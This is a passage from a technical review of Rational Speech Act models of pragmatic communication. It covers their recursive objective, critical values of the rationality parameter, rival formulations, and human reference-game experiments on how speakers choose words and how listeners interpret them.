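With enough imprecision, every run settled, and each word always covered a single region. Imprecision also made languages that evolved separately more alike, by a measure that allowed for the arbitrary choice of which word goes with which region. A moderate amount helped speakers of these languages understand each other better. Franke and Correia describe this as an advantage "not of vagueness itself, but of its cause".

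O'Connor reaches a similar result for individual learners. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a successful choice becomes more likely in the same situation. O'Connor's learners also generalise to similar situations. For example, if a sender starts by choosing between two signals at random and succeeds once with signal 1 in state 5, it then uses signal 1 with probability 0.85 in state 5, 0.79 in states 4 and 6, and 0.62 in states 3 and 7. A success near a boundary therefore always strengthens the same signal on the other side, so the boundary can never become sharp.

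Learners who do not generalise end up with higher payoffs if they have enough time. But when there are many states, few signals and little time, learners who generalise do better because they learn faster. O'Connor accepts that vagueness is inefficient and explains it as the by-product of a beneficial learning rule.

Neither set of simulations tested whether this speed would let imprecise speakers displace precise ones, because each way of learning was simulated separately. Correia and Franke put populations with different levels of imprecision into competition. When everyone could imitate and talk to everyone else, the precise population increased its share in all 25 runs with two populations and all 25 with three. It shared the imprecise speakers' advantage because copying them helped it learn orderly categories faster.

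When people imitated only members of their own population, the precise speakers died out in 8 of the 25 runs with two populations and 4 of the 25 with three. In six of those eight runs, the two populations had settled on opposite conventions, so one used the word for tall people that the other used for short people. A population with an early lead in such a contest can win even if its category boundaries are blurred, because more people understand it. But forming orderly categories first was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning. The winners would have communicated better among themselves if they had used the same convention with sharper perception.

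## What repeated reasoning between speaker and listener optimises

Most RSA models stop after one or two rounds of reasoning, but the equations can run for any number of rounds. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved in 2020 that another round does not always help speaker and listener understand each other better, and identified a different quantity that never falls from one round to the next.

### The joint objective

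The quantity depends on both players:

$$G_\alpha[S, L] = H_S(M \mid W) + \alpha\, E_S[U]$$

Here *M* and *W* stand for the message and the state. The first term is the entropy of the speaker's choices in each state, averaged over the states. The second is α times the expected utility:

$$H_S(M \mid W) = -\sum_{w} P(w) \sum_m S(m \mid w) \ln S(m \mid w)$$

$$E_S[U] = \sum_{w} P(w) \sum_m S(m \mid w)\big[\ln L(w \mid m) - C(m)\big]$$

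Hold the listener fixed first. Each state then contributes separately to G, and by the entropy derivation of the SoftMax rule, the contribution of state *w* is

$$P(w)\big[\ln Z(w) - D_{KL}\big(S(\cdot \mid w) \,\|\, S^*(\cdot \mid w)\big)\big]$$

where S* is the SoftMax speaker's reply to this listener and *Z*(*w*) is the denominator of the SoftMax rule. The best speaker is therefore S*.

Now hold the speaker fixed. Let S(*m*) be how often the speaker uses *m* over all states, and let B(*w* | *m*) be the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives after *m*. Only one part of G contains L:

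$$\alpha \sum_m S(m) \sum_w B(w \mid m) \ln L(w \mid m) = -\alpha \sum_m S(m)\Big[H\big(B(\cdot \mid m)\big) + D_{KL}\big(B(\cdot \mid m) \,\|\, L(\cdot \mid m)\big)\Big]$$

The divergence is 0 when L = B, so the best listener is the one who applies Bayes' rule. Together the two steps give

$$G[S_t, L_{t-1}] \;\le\; G[S_t, L_t] \;\le\; G[S_{t+1}, L_t]$$

With *n* messages and no negative costs, G can't exceed ln *n*, so its value must converge, though not necessarily to the highest possible value. Each player's reply is the best one only against the other's current strategy, so another pair of strategies may do better.

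### Why expected utility can fall

The listener's step does not change the speaker's entropy, so any increase it produces in G comes from higher expected utility. The speaker's step can lower expected utility in exchange for higher entropy.

Suppose two patches of turquoise, one bluish and one greenish, are equally likely. The words "blue" and "green" fit both patches to some degree, and L0 gives the better-fitting patch a probability of 0.9 after either word. At α = 1/2, the odds that S1 uses the better word are √9 to 1, or 3 to 1. L1 allows for this and is less sure than L0 which patch is meant, so S2 uses the better word less often than S1.

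| Step | Speaker uses the better word | Listener's belief in the better-fitting patch | Entropy | Expected utility | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 replies to L0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.56 | −0.65 | 0.235 |
| L1 interprets S1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.281 |
| S2 replies to L1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.69 | 0.312 |
| L2 interprets S2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.347 |

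G rises at every step, but expected utility drops from −0.56 to −0.66 between the first and second full rounds, and in the limit the words convey no information.

The contrary conjecture rested on simulations. In *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018) generated 200 random lexicons for each of several sizes, from 10 words and 10 states up to 50 of each, and ran 50 rounds of reasoning on each lexicon. They measured the probability that a listener sampling a state from its beliefs picks the right one. For every size, accuracy rose with more rounds, mostly in the first few. They took this to extend Gerhard Jäger's 2011 result that success never falls from one step to the next when players maximise exactly.

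All their simulations used α = 1. In the turquoise example at α = 1/2, their accuracy measure also falls, from 0.70 for S1 and L0 to 0.57 for S2 and L1, so the disagreement does not come from using accuracy instead of log probability. In *Emergence of Pragmatic Reasoning from Least-Effort Optimization*, Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy give a case with three states and three messages in which expected utility rises with depth at α = 2 and falls at α ≈ 0.955.

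They suspect that earlier simulations did not show the effect because the first speaker's choices are usually close to random. If S1's entropy is as high as the literal meanings allow, later speakers cannot have higher entropy. Since G never falls, expected utility then cannot drop below its starting value.

### The critical value of α

At α = 1/2 the odds in the turquoise example go from 9 to 3 to 1.7. At α = 2 they go from 9 to 81 to 6,561. To see the general pattern, take any two states *w* and *w′* and any two messages *m* and *m′*, and divide the listener's odds of *w* against *w′* after *m* by the same odds after *m′*:

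$$R = \frac{L(w \mid m)\,/\,L(w' \mid m)}{L(w \mid m')\,/\,L(w' \mid m')}$$

As with the short and long synonyms, costs and priors cancel, and each round raises R to the power α. If no meaning strictly excludes a state, every such ratio starts as a positive finite number. When α is below 1, these ratios all approach 1, so the listener ends up with the same beliefs after every message. When α is above 1, any ratio other than 1 moves further from 1.

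Zaslavsky and colleagues also worked out which strategies give the highest G. With a Bayesian listener and no costs,

$$G = (\alpha - 1)\, I(W; M) + H(M) - \alpha H(W)$$

where I(*W*; *M*) is the mutual information, the average amount that a message reveals about the state, H(*M*) is the entropy of overall message use, and H(*W*) is the entropy of the prior. Suppose there are K equally likely states and K messages. Then neither I nor H(*M*) can exceed ln K.

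- For α below 1, information lowers G. The best speaker picks messages uniformly at random whatever the state, and G is (1 − α) ln K.
- For α above 1, information raises G. The best speaker has a different message for each state and always uses it, and G is 0.
- At α = 1, information drops out. Every speaker who uses the K messages equally often overall scores 0, whether they talk at random or follow a perfect code.

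R does not change at α = 1, so the starting point determines which of the tied strategies the players reach. For two states and two messages, Yuan and colleagues use the fact that R is constant to derive the end point. In the turquoise example, the players stay at 0.9 for ever.

Random talk is optimal below α = 1 for any prior and any number of messages. If messages have costs, the best speaker below α = 1 uses lower-cost messages more often, but still uses each message equally often in every state. Above α = 1, the one-to-one code is not always optimal. Suppose there are two states, one with a prior of 0.9, and two costless messages, and α = 1.5. A one-to-one code scores 0 and random talk scores 0.21. A speaker scores 0.24 by always using the second message in the rare state, and using the first message 59% of the time and the second 41% of the time in the common state.

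### "Some" and "all" at greater depths

The literal meanings of "some" and "all" do exclude a state, since "all" is false when cookies are left. Let *q* be the probability that the speaker says "some" in the all-state. After "some", the listener gives the all-state a probability of *q*/(1 + *q*), and the next speaker's odds of saying "some" there are

$$\frac{q_{t+1}}{1 - q_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{q_t}{1 + q_t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

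At α = 1 this simplifies to 1/*q*ₜ₊₁ = 1/*q*ₜ + 2. S1 says "some" with probability 1/3, so S2 says it with probability 1/5, S3 with probability 1/7, and the speaker at depth *t* with probability 1/(2*t* + 1).

| α | S1 | S2 | S3 | S10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 0 (nearly) | 0 |

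Below α = 1, the players cannot end up talking at random here, because "all" always identifies the all-state and no speaker may use it in the other state. But they do not reach the perfect code either. Suppose the speaker says "some" in the all-state with a small probability *q*. A listener who hears "some" then gives the all-state a probability of about *q*, so the next speaker's odds of saying "some" there are about *q*^α. If α is below 1, *q*^α is larger than *q*, and "some" becomes more common again. At α = 1/2, *q* stops changing when *q*/(1 − *q*) equals the square root of *q*/(1 + *q*), which gives *q* = 1/3.

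The objective leads to the same conclusion. A small *q* adds about as much entropy as it takes away in expected utility, so at α = 1/2 the entropy gain from occasionally saying "some" about an empty plate is about twice the weighted utility loss. At α = 1 the gain and loss almost cancel, but the perfect code still scores slightly higher. Only speakers who use both words equally often overall can score 0, and a speaker who must say "some" whenever cookies are left uses the words equally often only by never saying "some" about an empty plate. Because the difference in score is so small, *q* shrinks slowly at α = 1.

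A speaker who follows the SoftMax rule at every step can therefore end in a pure strategy, even with an α as low as 1. So someone who never says "some" about an empty plate isn't necessarily maximising exactly. They may be moderately noisy and assume a great deal of mutual reasoning. A single frequency can't distinguish these explanations, because speakers say "some" one time in five both at depth 2 with α = 1 and at depth 1 with α = 2. But depth is not simply a substitute for α, as Zaslavsky and colleagues stress. With α = 1/2, no amount of reasoning brings the frequency of "some" below the 1/3 that a single round produces at α = 1.

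In the free choice game, literal meanings prevent RSA reasoning from ever reaching the best code. The game has three equally likely states and three messages. When α is above 1, a truthful one-to-one code in which "You may take an apple or a pear" means free choice has the highest possible G. However, "You may take an apple" and the "or" sentence are both true when only the apple is allowed and when the hearer may choose, so the ratio R for these two sentences and two states starts at exactly 1 and stays there. The speaker's odds of using the apple sentence rather than the "or" sentence, ρ to 1, are therefore the same in both states.

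When only the apple is allowed, the speaker says "or" with probability 1/(1 + ρ). When the hearer may choose, the pear sentence competes too, and the probability falls to 1/(1 + 2ρ). So "or" is evidence against free choice at every depth and every α above 0, and the listener's probability for free choice stays between 1/5 and 1/3. This proves that neither a higher α nor more rounds restores the inference, as Champollion and colleagues had reported.

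### Penalising information instead of precision

Entropy is an odd thing for a speaker to want for its own sake. Zaslavsky and colleagues propose an alternative from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compressing a signal when some loss is acceptable. The speaker encodes the state, the listener decodes it, and together they minimise

$$F_\alpha[S, L] = I(W; M) - \alpha\, E_S[U] = H(M) - G_\alpha[S, L]$$

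This objective produces the speaker, familiar from the problem of synonyms, who weights each message by its overall frequency. The weights come from the previous round, and the listener still applies Bayes' rule:

$$S_t(m \mid w) \propto S_{t-1}(m)\, \exp\big(\alpha\, U_{t-1}(m, w)\big), \qquad S_t(m) = \sum_w P(w)\, S_t(m \mid w)$$

This differs from giving rare words a fixed cost, because the frequencies change as the reasoning proceeds. If messages have no cost and the listener is Bayesian, F equals (1 − α) I(*W*; *M*) + αH(*W*). The critical value of α is again 1, but this time the result needs no assumption about the prior or the number of messages. The best speaker reveals as little as possible when α is below 1 and as much as possible when it is above 1. When α equals 1, all fixed points of the reasoning are equally good.

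In the all-state of the cookie example, once the listener is responding to the rate-distortion speaker's actual habits, each round multiplies that speaker's odds of saying "some" by (1 + 1/*q*)^(1 − α). At α = 1/2, the standard speaker's frequency of "some" in this state settles at 1/3, while the rate-distortion speaker gets closer to saying "some" about every plate. Using one word for every plate takes the least effort, and "some" is never false in this example. At α = 1, the rate-distortion speaker's frequency of "some" in the all-state stays at its value after the first round, and at α = 2 it goes to 0.

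The two speakers also differ when the modeller adds a message that is true of everything, such as "friend" in the game with three faces that Zaslavsky and colleagues use. At α = 0.5, the standard speaker talks almost at random, while the rate-distortion speaker says "friend" every time. At α = 3 both communicate perfectly, but the standard speaker uses "friend" as a second name for one of the faces. This doesn't lower utility, since the listener learns which face it names, and it raises G by (ln 2)/3, or 0.23. The second name makes no difference to the rate-distortion speaker's objective. In the standard model, repeated reasoning with a high α therefore leads to a pure strategy only if there are no spare messages.

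The two models fit the reference-game data of Vogel and colleagues about equally well. *Teasing apart models of pragmatics using optimal reference game design* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches all valid lexicons with four words and four objects for the one on which the models disagree most. In that game, a speaker says "ball" and the listener chooses among four trays. One tray holds a ball and the only apple, and another holds a ball and two things that also appear elsewhere. For α above 1, the standard listener prefers the second tray, because a speaker who meant the first could have said "apple". The rate-distortion speaker is less likely to say "apple" because the word is rare in this game, so its listener leans towards the first tray.

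Of 119 participants, 71% chose the tray with the apple and 23% the other. With equal priors, the standard listener would give the apple tray at most 60%, and only as α approaches 0. The rate-distortion listener, starting from a speaker who chooses at random among true words, would give the apple tray 60% at α = 1 and about 72% when α is near 0. Zhou and colleagues, who used priors measured in a separate group, rejected the standard model at every α but could not reject the rate-distortion model for α between 0.01 and 0.9.

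This result supports weighting words by frequency, but it comes from a single question about a single lexicon. It also fits poorly with the first experiment, a game of the same kind. The best values of α there were 1.4 for the standard model and 2.4 for the variant, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 in the second experiment. If α described a stable property of speakers, it should not cross the critical value when the objects on the trays change.

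### Rival objectives and extensions

A year before the proof, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a different account of full recursion in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*. They draw on the theory of optimal transport, whose original problem was how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. They fix both the prior over states and how often the speaker uses each message, then look for the least-effort way to match the two. Their procedure raises the literal listener's probabilities to a power λ once, then rescales rows and columns in turn until their totals match the two fixed distributions. They regard RSA models as one or two steps of this procedure, often far from its optimum.

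With α = λ = 1, equal priors and no costs, the recursions in RSA and the transport model coincide. Otherwise they differ, because RSA applies its exponent in every round. With λ = 2, the turquoise speaker in the transport model uses the better word 98.8% of the time, however long the rescaling continues. With α = 2, the RSA speaker starts at 98.8% and approaches 100% over further rounds. The transport model therefore has no critical value. Zaslavsky and colleagues reply that the transport model describes only a single iteration of RSA unless α = 1.

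The transport model's one clear advantage is that, as Wang and colleagues prove, two people who differ slightly in what they take for granted will have only slightly different communication plans. Deep RSA reasoning with α above 1 does not guarantee this. For example, with two equally likely states and two messages, starting ratios of 1.01 and 0.99 lead to opposite codes.

Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, object that iterated models depend heavily on where they start, and call their convergence "poorly understood". The free choice game does show this dependence, but the complaint about convergence is overstated for RSA, since the value of G always converges. In their own model, the players look for an equilibrium directly. Each maximises the chance of successful communication, minus any cost and a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of their strategy from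 a "default semantics". The penalty never goes away, so the players cannot drift far from ordinary usage.

This model assigns a costly synonym to the rarer state without needing lexical uncertainty. In its update rule, a state's prior multiplies the speaker's payoffs but not the term that keeps the speaker close to the default meanings, so the speaker avoids the costly word more strictly in the common state. In G, the prior multiplies both entropy and utility, so it has no such effect. On four reference games, the best settings of the three models correlated with human judgements at 0.951 for RSA, 0.950 for the rate-distortion variant and 0.960 for regularised conventions. Differences this small are weak evidence about which objective people pursue.

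Once the objective is explicit, a model can optimise it directly, without back-and-forth reasoning. In *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021) trained a neural network on human colour names without showing it the surrounding colours. They then raised G in each new context by gradient descent, which adjusts all of the network's parameters in small steps. Given a human description, the resulting listener picked the right one of three colours 87.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for one round of ordinary RSA and 83.4% for the listener without pragmatic reasoning.

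At α = 1.17, both methods gave higher G, but their speakers matched people's choice of words less well than the plain speaker did. For two nearly identical colours that people called "gray" in one context and "purple" in another, the RSA speaker chose "blue" and "red". Hu and colleagues suspect that it exploited small differences in how well the words fit.

*Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends the objective to conversations in which both sides have private information, such as a patient's symptoms and a doctor's expertise. The paper's test game has a row of cards, each with a letter and a number. One player sees only the letters and the other only the numbers, and they must find the card marked A1.

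The entropy term is now the entropy of the current message, given what the speaker knows and everything said so far. The utility is the log probability that the listener gives to the right answer, minus cost. The speaker doesn't know what the listener knows, so they average over what it might be, giving more weight to possibilities that better explain the listener's earlier messages. The players maximise a separate objective at each turn, so the guarantee of improvement covers only the rounds of reasoning behind one message, not the whole conversation, where a less informative question now might lead to a more useful answer later.

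## Experiments on how people choose and interpret messages

Most tests of RSA models use reference games, in which a speaker describes one of a few objects and a listener has to identify it. The experimenter fixes the possible objects and words, so the utility of every message is known. These games test the choice rule better than the utility, because the speaker always knows which object is meant.

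### Bets on words

Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online, and each contributed one answer. Of these, 206 divided bets between two words for an object, and 263 bet as listeners. The other 276 bet on an unknown word, and their bets measured the prior. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and fitted no parameters. The speakers' mean bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 and the listeners' at 0.99. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, which follow from literal meaning alone, the listeners' correlation was 0.87.

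These figures are weaker evidence for α = 1 than they look, because a correlation measures whether predictions and data rise together but not how far they rise. The experiment had seven types of context. In four of them the two words fit equally many objects, and in the other three one word was more informative by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3. In those three, a speaker with α = 1 should choose the more informative word 60%, 67% and 75% of the time, while a speaker with α = 3 should choose it 77%, 89% and 96% of the time. But the predictions for α = 1 would still correlate at 0.99 with the choices of speakers whose α was 3, and at 0.94 with the choices of exact maximisers who broke ties evenly.

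Bets also don't measure how often a speaker would use each word. Someone who divides the points 67 to 33 between "circle" and "blue" might still say "circle" every time.

### What speakers choose when they must pick one word

Qing and Franke (2015) ran a forced-choice version of the game. The objects were a blue circle, a green square and a blue square, and the words were "blue", "green", "circle" and "square". Franke's chapter *Bayesian data analysis*, in an online textbook, gives the raw counts, which total 144 choices for each object. These counts are enough to estimate α by hand.

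For the blue circle, participants chose "circle" over "blue" by 135 to 9. Without a cost term, these odds of 15 to 1 require an α of 3.9. For the green square, they chose "green" over "square" by 119 to 25, which requires an α of 2.3. The gain in informativeness is the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from a preference for naming shapes. Adding a cost for colour words and fitting all three objects together gives an α of about 3.0 and a cost of about 0.13.

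| Object and word | Observed | SoftMax, α = 1, no cost | SoftMax, α = 3, colour words cost 0.13 | Exact maximiser who sometimes guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle: "circle" | 94% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Green square: "green" | 83% | 67% | 84% | 83% |
| Blue square: "square" | 56% | 50% | 60% | 56% |

The last column describes a different kind of speaker. On 76% of occasions this speaker picks the most informative word, choosing at random between two that are equally informative. On the other 24% the speaker ignores informativeness and names the shape about three times out of four. This account has two free parameters, like the SoftMax account with a cost, and fits slightly better, but with 144 choices per object the difference is well within sampling error. These counts therefore reject α = 1 and a maximiser who never lapses, but they do not distinguish graded choice from exact maximisation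 with lapses.

To distinguish a SoftMax speaker from one who merely lapses, an experiment has to vary how much better the best word is than the alternatives. The SoftMax speaker should make more mistakes when the gap is small, while the lapsing speaker should make mistakes equally often whatever the gap. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, collected suitable data from 1,143 speakers, who each named one object. The objects were fish, boots, tables and mitts in four colours. Where one word was more informative, speakers chose it 97% of the time if it named the shape and 89% if it named the colour.

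In their most familiar type of context, with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, the choices correspond to an α of about 3.7 and another mild preference for shape words. A SoftMax speaker with these settings would name the colour about 70% of the time when it fits two objects and the shape fits three, and 97% of the time when the colour is unique and the shape fits all three. But the observed rates of colour words hardly varied between types of context, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 50 people answered in each condition, so sampling error alone would produce nearly that much variation.

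This favours a speaker who usually maximises and sometimes lapses. Frank and Goodman's betting data suggest otherwise, since a fixed rate of error would have given a correlation of 0.94 instead of 0.98. Perhaps people have graded beliefs about which word is better, and express them when dividing bets but act on the stronger belief when they have to speak. Neither study was designed to test this.

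### Do listeners reason about the speaker?

The listeners in Qing and Franke's experiment behaved less consistently. After "blue", 115 of 180 chose the blue square, the more probable choice under L1 when the priors are equal. Franke compares two predictions for this proportion, 50% from a literal listener and 60% from L1 at α = 1. The data are about 640 times as likely under the L1 prediction. After "square", however, only 62 of 179 chose the blue square, and these data are more than two million times as likely under the literal prediction.

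The objects differed greatly in salience. When 240 other people had to guess the referent of an unintelligible word, 58% chose the green square, 30% the blue circle and 13% the blue square. Given this prior and the speakers' actual choices, a listener should have assigned the blue square a 75% chance after "blue" and 41% after "square". The actual listeners chose it 64% and 35% of the time. A literal listener with the same prior would have chosen it only 30% and 18% of the time. The actual listeners therefore allowed for the speaker's alternatives, but by less than the speakers' choices justified.

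The estimate of α depends heavily on the prior. The answers to "blue" imply an α of 2.9 with the salience prior and 1.3 with equal priors. The answers to "square" imply an α of 2.0 with the salience prior, but no positive α can produce them with equal priors.

The model's fit also depends on which of the imagined listeners has the prior. Franke first gives it to both L0 and L1, and the fitted model cannot reproduce the data it was fitted to. If L0 already expects the green square, then "square" identifies it fairly well, so only an α of nearly 8 can explain why people said "green" so often. With that α, the model predicts that speakers will say "blue" for the blue square 98% of the time, because L0 would take "square" to mean the green one, but they said "blue" 44% of the time. Franke gets a much better fit by leaving the prior out of L0, the same change that helped with Mary and Peter.

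Sikos and colleagues doubt that listeners in such games reason about speakers at all. Their rival model is a literal listener who picks among the objects that fit the word in proportion to their salience. The RSA listener approaches this model as α falls to 0. Over 24 conditions and 1,098 listeners, the RSA model with α = 1 correlated with people's choices at 0.87, which looks like a replication of Frank and Goodman. The literal listener did better, at 0.89. Many conditions don't distinguish the models, because the word either identifies one object or leaves identical candidates. In the eight conditions where the models disagree, the correlation was 0.84 for the literal listener and 0.69 for the RSA model.

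One of those conditions has two blue boots and a blue mitt. A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so listeners who hear "blue" should favour the boots. But 79% of listeners chose the mitt, which 69% had also chosen as the most salient object. With that 69% as the prior, RSA predicts 58% at α = 1 and 17% at α = 3.7, the value that fits the speakers. The condition may be a slightly unfair test of RSA, since no word can single out either boot and listeners might not expect a speaker to try.

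The set of a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot makes a cleaner test because the three objects were about equally salient. Sikos and colleagues used this set in three experiments. The second, with 960 listeners, used only this set. In the third, 405 listeners had to help a bomb squad disarm a device, and people rated this version as more engaging.

| | "Blue": chose the blue boot over the blue mitt | "Boot": chose the blue boot over the green boot |
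|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 49% | 46% |
| Experiment 2 | 64% | 45% |
| Experiment 3 | 61% | 37% |
| Bayes' rule applied to the speakers of experiment 1, equal priors | 84% | 87% |

Listeners responded to colour words roughly as the RSA model predicts, except in the first experiment, but their responses to shape words did not fit the model. Salience cannot explain the difference because it was the same for both kinds of word. Listeners who expected speakers to prefer nouns would treat "boot" as weaker evidence than "blue", but with equal priors this could not bring the figure below 50%.

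The last row shows how much information listeners left unused. The model describes speakers well if α is around 3 or 4. It also has listeners apply Bayes' rule to such speakers, which people mostly don't do in one-shot games. Sikos and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people recruited for their first experiment because they were not native or fluent speakers of English. They warn that earlier online studies often checked only a participant's location.

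### Noisy individuals or a mixture of consistent ones

A figure such as 64% could mean that each listener leans slightly towards one object, or that some listeners always choose it and others guess. To find out which, *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) tested each participant on 66 trials. Excluding the 15% of participants who made the most errors left 51 listeners and 50 speakers.

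The objects were robots and monsters with hats or scarves. Players could not say "robot" or "scarf". In a simple trial, the listener gets the message "red hat" and sees a robot and a green monster, both wearing red hats. The speaker could have described the monster another way but had no other message for the robot, so even a listener who assumes only that the speaker is truthful can infer that the message refers to the robot.

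In a complex trial, the message might be "green monster" and the possible referents a green monster in a red hat, a green monster in a blue hat and a robot in a red hat. Each monster has two true descriptions, so the listener can't choose between them by assuming only that the speaker is truthful. But a speaker who meant the monster in the blue hat could have identified it uniquely with "blue hat", whereas "red hat" also fits the robot. A listener who expects an informative speaker will therefore choose the monster in the red hat.

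Listeners chose the target 77% of the time in simple trials and 57% in complex ones. Speakers faced matching problems and chose the target message 82% and 53% of the time. If everyone is an ordinary RSA speaker or listener, the best α is 2.53 for speakers and 1.60 for listeners, and the predictions correlate with the group data at 0.997. (Franke and Degen write λ for α, and add a small probability of choosing a false message.)

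The individual data look different. Franke and Degen fitted a model in which each person belongs to one of three types, and estimated how common each type is:

| Steps of reasoning | Speakers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| None: any true message or fitting object | 12% | 30% |
| One: speakers reply to a literal listener, listeners to a merely truthful speaker | 84% | 56% |
| Two: speakers reply to a one-step listener, listeners to an informative speaker | 4% | 14% |

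The standard RSA model assumes that speakers take one step of reasoning and listeners take two. This is nearly right for speakers. The data favour a population with 95% one-step speakers over an unrestricted mixture by a factor of about 4, but they disfavour one with 99% by a factor of about 250. The standard model fits listeners badly, since the data favour the unrestricted mixture over even a population with 95% two-step listeners by a factor of more than 30 billion.

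The group value of α partly reflected these differences between people. Allowing for types raises it from 2.53 to 3.33 for speakers, so a one-step speaker chooses the more informative message 91% of the time instead of 85%. The remaining 9% is variation within individuals, or at least variation that the three types do not explain. Speakers in this game were therefore mostly of one type, with some noise in each person's choices, while listeners were of different types.

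For listeners α rises from 1.60 to 5.86, but the two numbers are not on the same scale. In the model with types, the one-step listener's α multiplies a difference in probability (2/3 against 1/3 in a simple trial), whereas the RSA speaker's α multiplies a difference in logarithms. With α at 5.86, the odds of this listener choosing the target over its competitor in that trial are about 7 to 1. Franke and Degen also assume that everyone shares the same α and keeps the same type throughout. They found no sign that listeners improved with practice.

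*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* describes the same listeners more simply. In each kind of trial, a person either chose at about chance between target and competitor or chose the target at least 75% of the time. The paper proposes learning during the game as a source of the differences between people. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, measured logical reasoning, working memory and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think). They report that logical reasoning and theory of mind both improved performance.

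*High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, however, argues that people can do well in Franke and Degen's game without reasoning about the speaker, and that experimenters should ask them how they reached their answers. If this is right, some of the 14% of listeners who seemed to take two steps may have used a shortcut that happened to favour the same object.

Listeners may also take fewer reasoning steps because they think the speaker's reasoning ability is limited. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compared how people interpret messages from children and from adults, and found that the listener's view of the speaker's ability affects the interpretation. This supports treating a listener's α as an expectation about the speaker. It also makes the model harder to test with anonymous online partners, because researchers don't know how clever participants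 think those partners are.

Speakers seem to vary more in freer settings. In *Analyzing Speaker Strategy in Referential Communication*, McMahan and Stone (2020) fitted a model with hidden strategies to a corpus of people describing things to each other. They found systematic evidence in the utterances that speakers reason in different ways, sometimes more about language and sometimes more about what their partner can work out.

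### Why near-perfect correlations settle so little

Vogel and colleagues published data in 2014 that modellers have used to compare depths of reasoning. The game has three faces: one with only a mustache, one with glasses and a mustache, and one with a hat and glasses. A listener who hears "glasses" has to choose between two faces, and should prefer the one with a mustache because the speaker could have identified the other by saying "hat".

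Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted both of their models to these answers, with equal priors and no costs. Standard RSA fitted best at α = 0.9 and a depth of one round, with a correlation of 0.98. The rate-distortion variant, which penalises information instead of precision, fitted best at α = 1.2 and a depth of five rounds, with a correlation of 0.97. Both models fitted worse at greater depths, except for the variant at α = 1, which never changes after the first round.

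The fits disagree about the number of rounds and about whether α lies above or below its critical value of 1, but the data provide little basis for choosing between them. Three words and three faces give nine numbers. Literal meaning fixes five of these, since "hat" must refer to the face with a hat and two of the other combinations are false. The remaining four form two pairs that each add up to 1, so only two numbers are free to vary. The predictions of a literal listener correlate at 0.96 with those of RSA at α = 1 and one round, so a correlation of 0.98 with human answers gives little evidence of pragmatic reasoning, let alone of its depth.

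The same game shows how α can stand in for depth, and where it can't:

| Setting | "Glasses": the face with a mustache | "Mustache": the face with only a mustache |
|---|---|---|
| One round, α = 1 | 60% | 67% |
| One round, α = 1.8 | 69% | 67% |
| Two rounds, α = 1 | 69% | 74% |

Answers to "mustache" can distinguish an extra round from a higher α, but answers to "glasses" cannot. In the first round, a speaker describing the face with glasses and a mustache has two equally informative words, whatever the value of α. If people reliably choose one answer to "mustache" more than 67% of the time, the model therefore needs a second round, or a prior or cost that favours that answer. However, the last two rows of the table correlate at 0.996 over all nine numbers, and telling them apart with much confidence would take several hundred answers to "mustache".

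Zaslavsky and colleagues stress that, in theory, α is no substitute for recursion depth. In a small data set, however, the two parameters can be impossible to separate. Choosing a lexicon for which the models make different predictions, as Zhou and colleagues did with the trays, would help more than collecting more rounds of answers from the same design.

### Speakers who know only part of the truth

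Goodman and Stuhlmüller's 2013 experiments come closer than reference games to testing Kullback-Leibler utility, because Laura may not know how many of her three letters contain checks. In two experiments, one on "some" and one on number words, listeners drew the usual implicature when the speaker had full knowledge. As the model predicts, the implicature weakened or disappeared when the speaker did not.

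To see how much of this depends on KL utility, suppose that each letter is equally likely to contain a check or not, that Laura can say "none", "some" or "all", and that α = 1. Before Laura says anything, the odds of exactly two checks against three are 3 to 1. The table shows these odds after listeners hear "some", for a speaker with KL utility and for the simpler speaker who samples one state from their own beliefs.

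| Letters Laura has opened | KL utility | Speaker who samples one state |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 24 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Two | 3 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| One | 2 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |

Both speakers produce the interaction between knowledge and interpretation. With KL utility, there is no implicature if any letter is unopened, because "all" might be false. With sampling, some of the implicature remains when Laura has opened two letters. To tell the two speakers apart, an experimenter would need precise estimates of these odds and a good measure of people's priors.

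The result does not distinguish a SoftMax speaker from an exact maximiser. With KL utility, both give the same figures for one and two letters, whatever the SoftMax speaker's α, as long as it is above 0. Only the 24 to 1 ratio depends on α.

### Redundant adjectives and blurred quantifiers

SoftMax and exact maximisation differ most in their predictions about messages that are true but not the best available. People frequently produce such messages when they describe objects. To identify the only small pin on a table, for example, they often say "the small blue pin", although "the small pin" would do. They mention colour unnecessarily more often than size.

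Frank and Goodman's game could not show this because speakers could use only one word. In *Are we Bayesian referring expression generators?*, Gatt, van Gompel and colleagues (2013) questioned the model's assumption that the choice of a property depends on its utility. They compared the model with other models of how people refer to things, especially PRO ("probabilistic referential overspecification").

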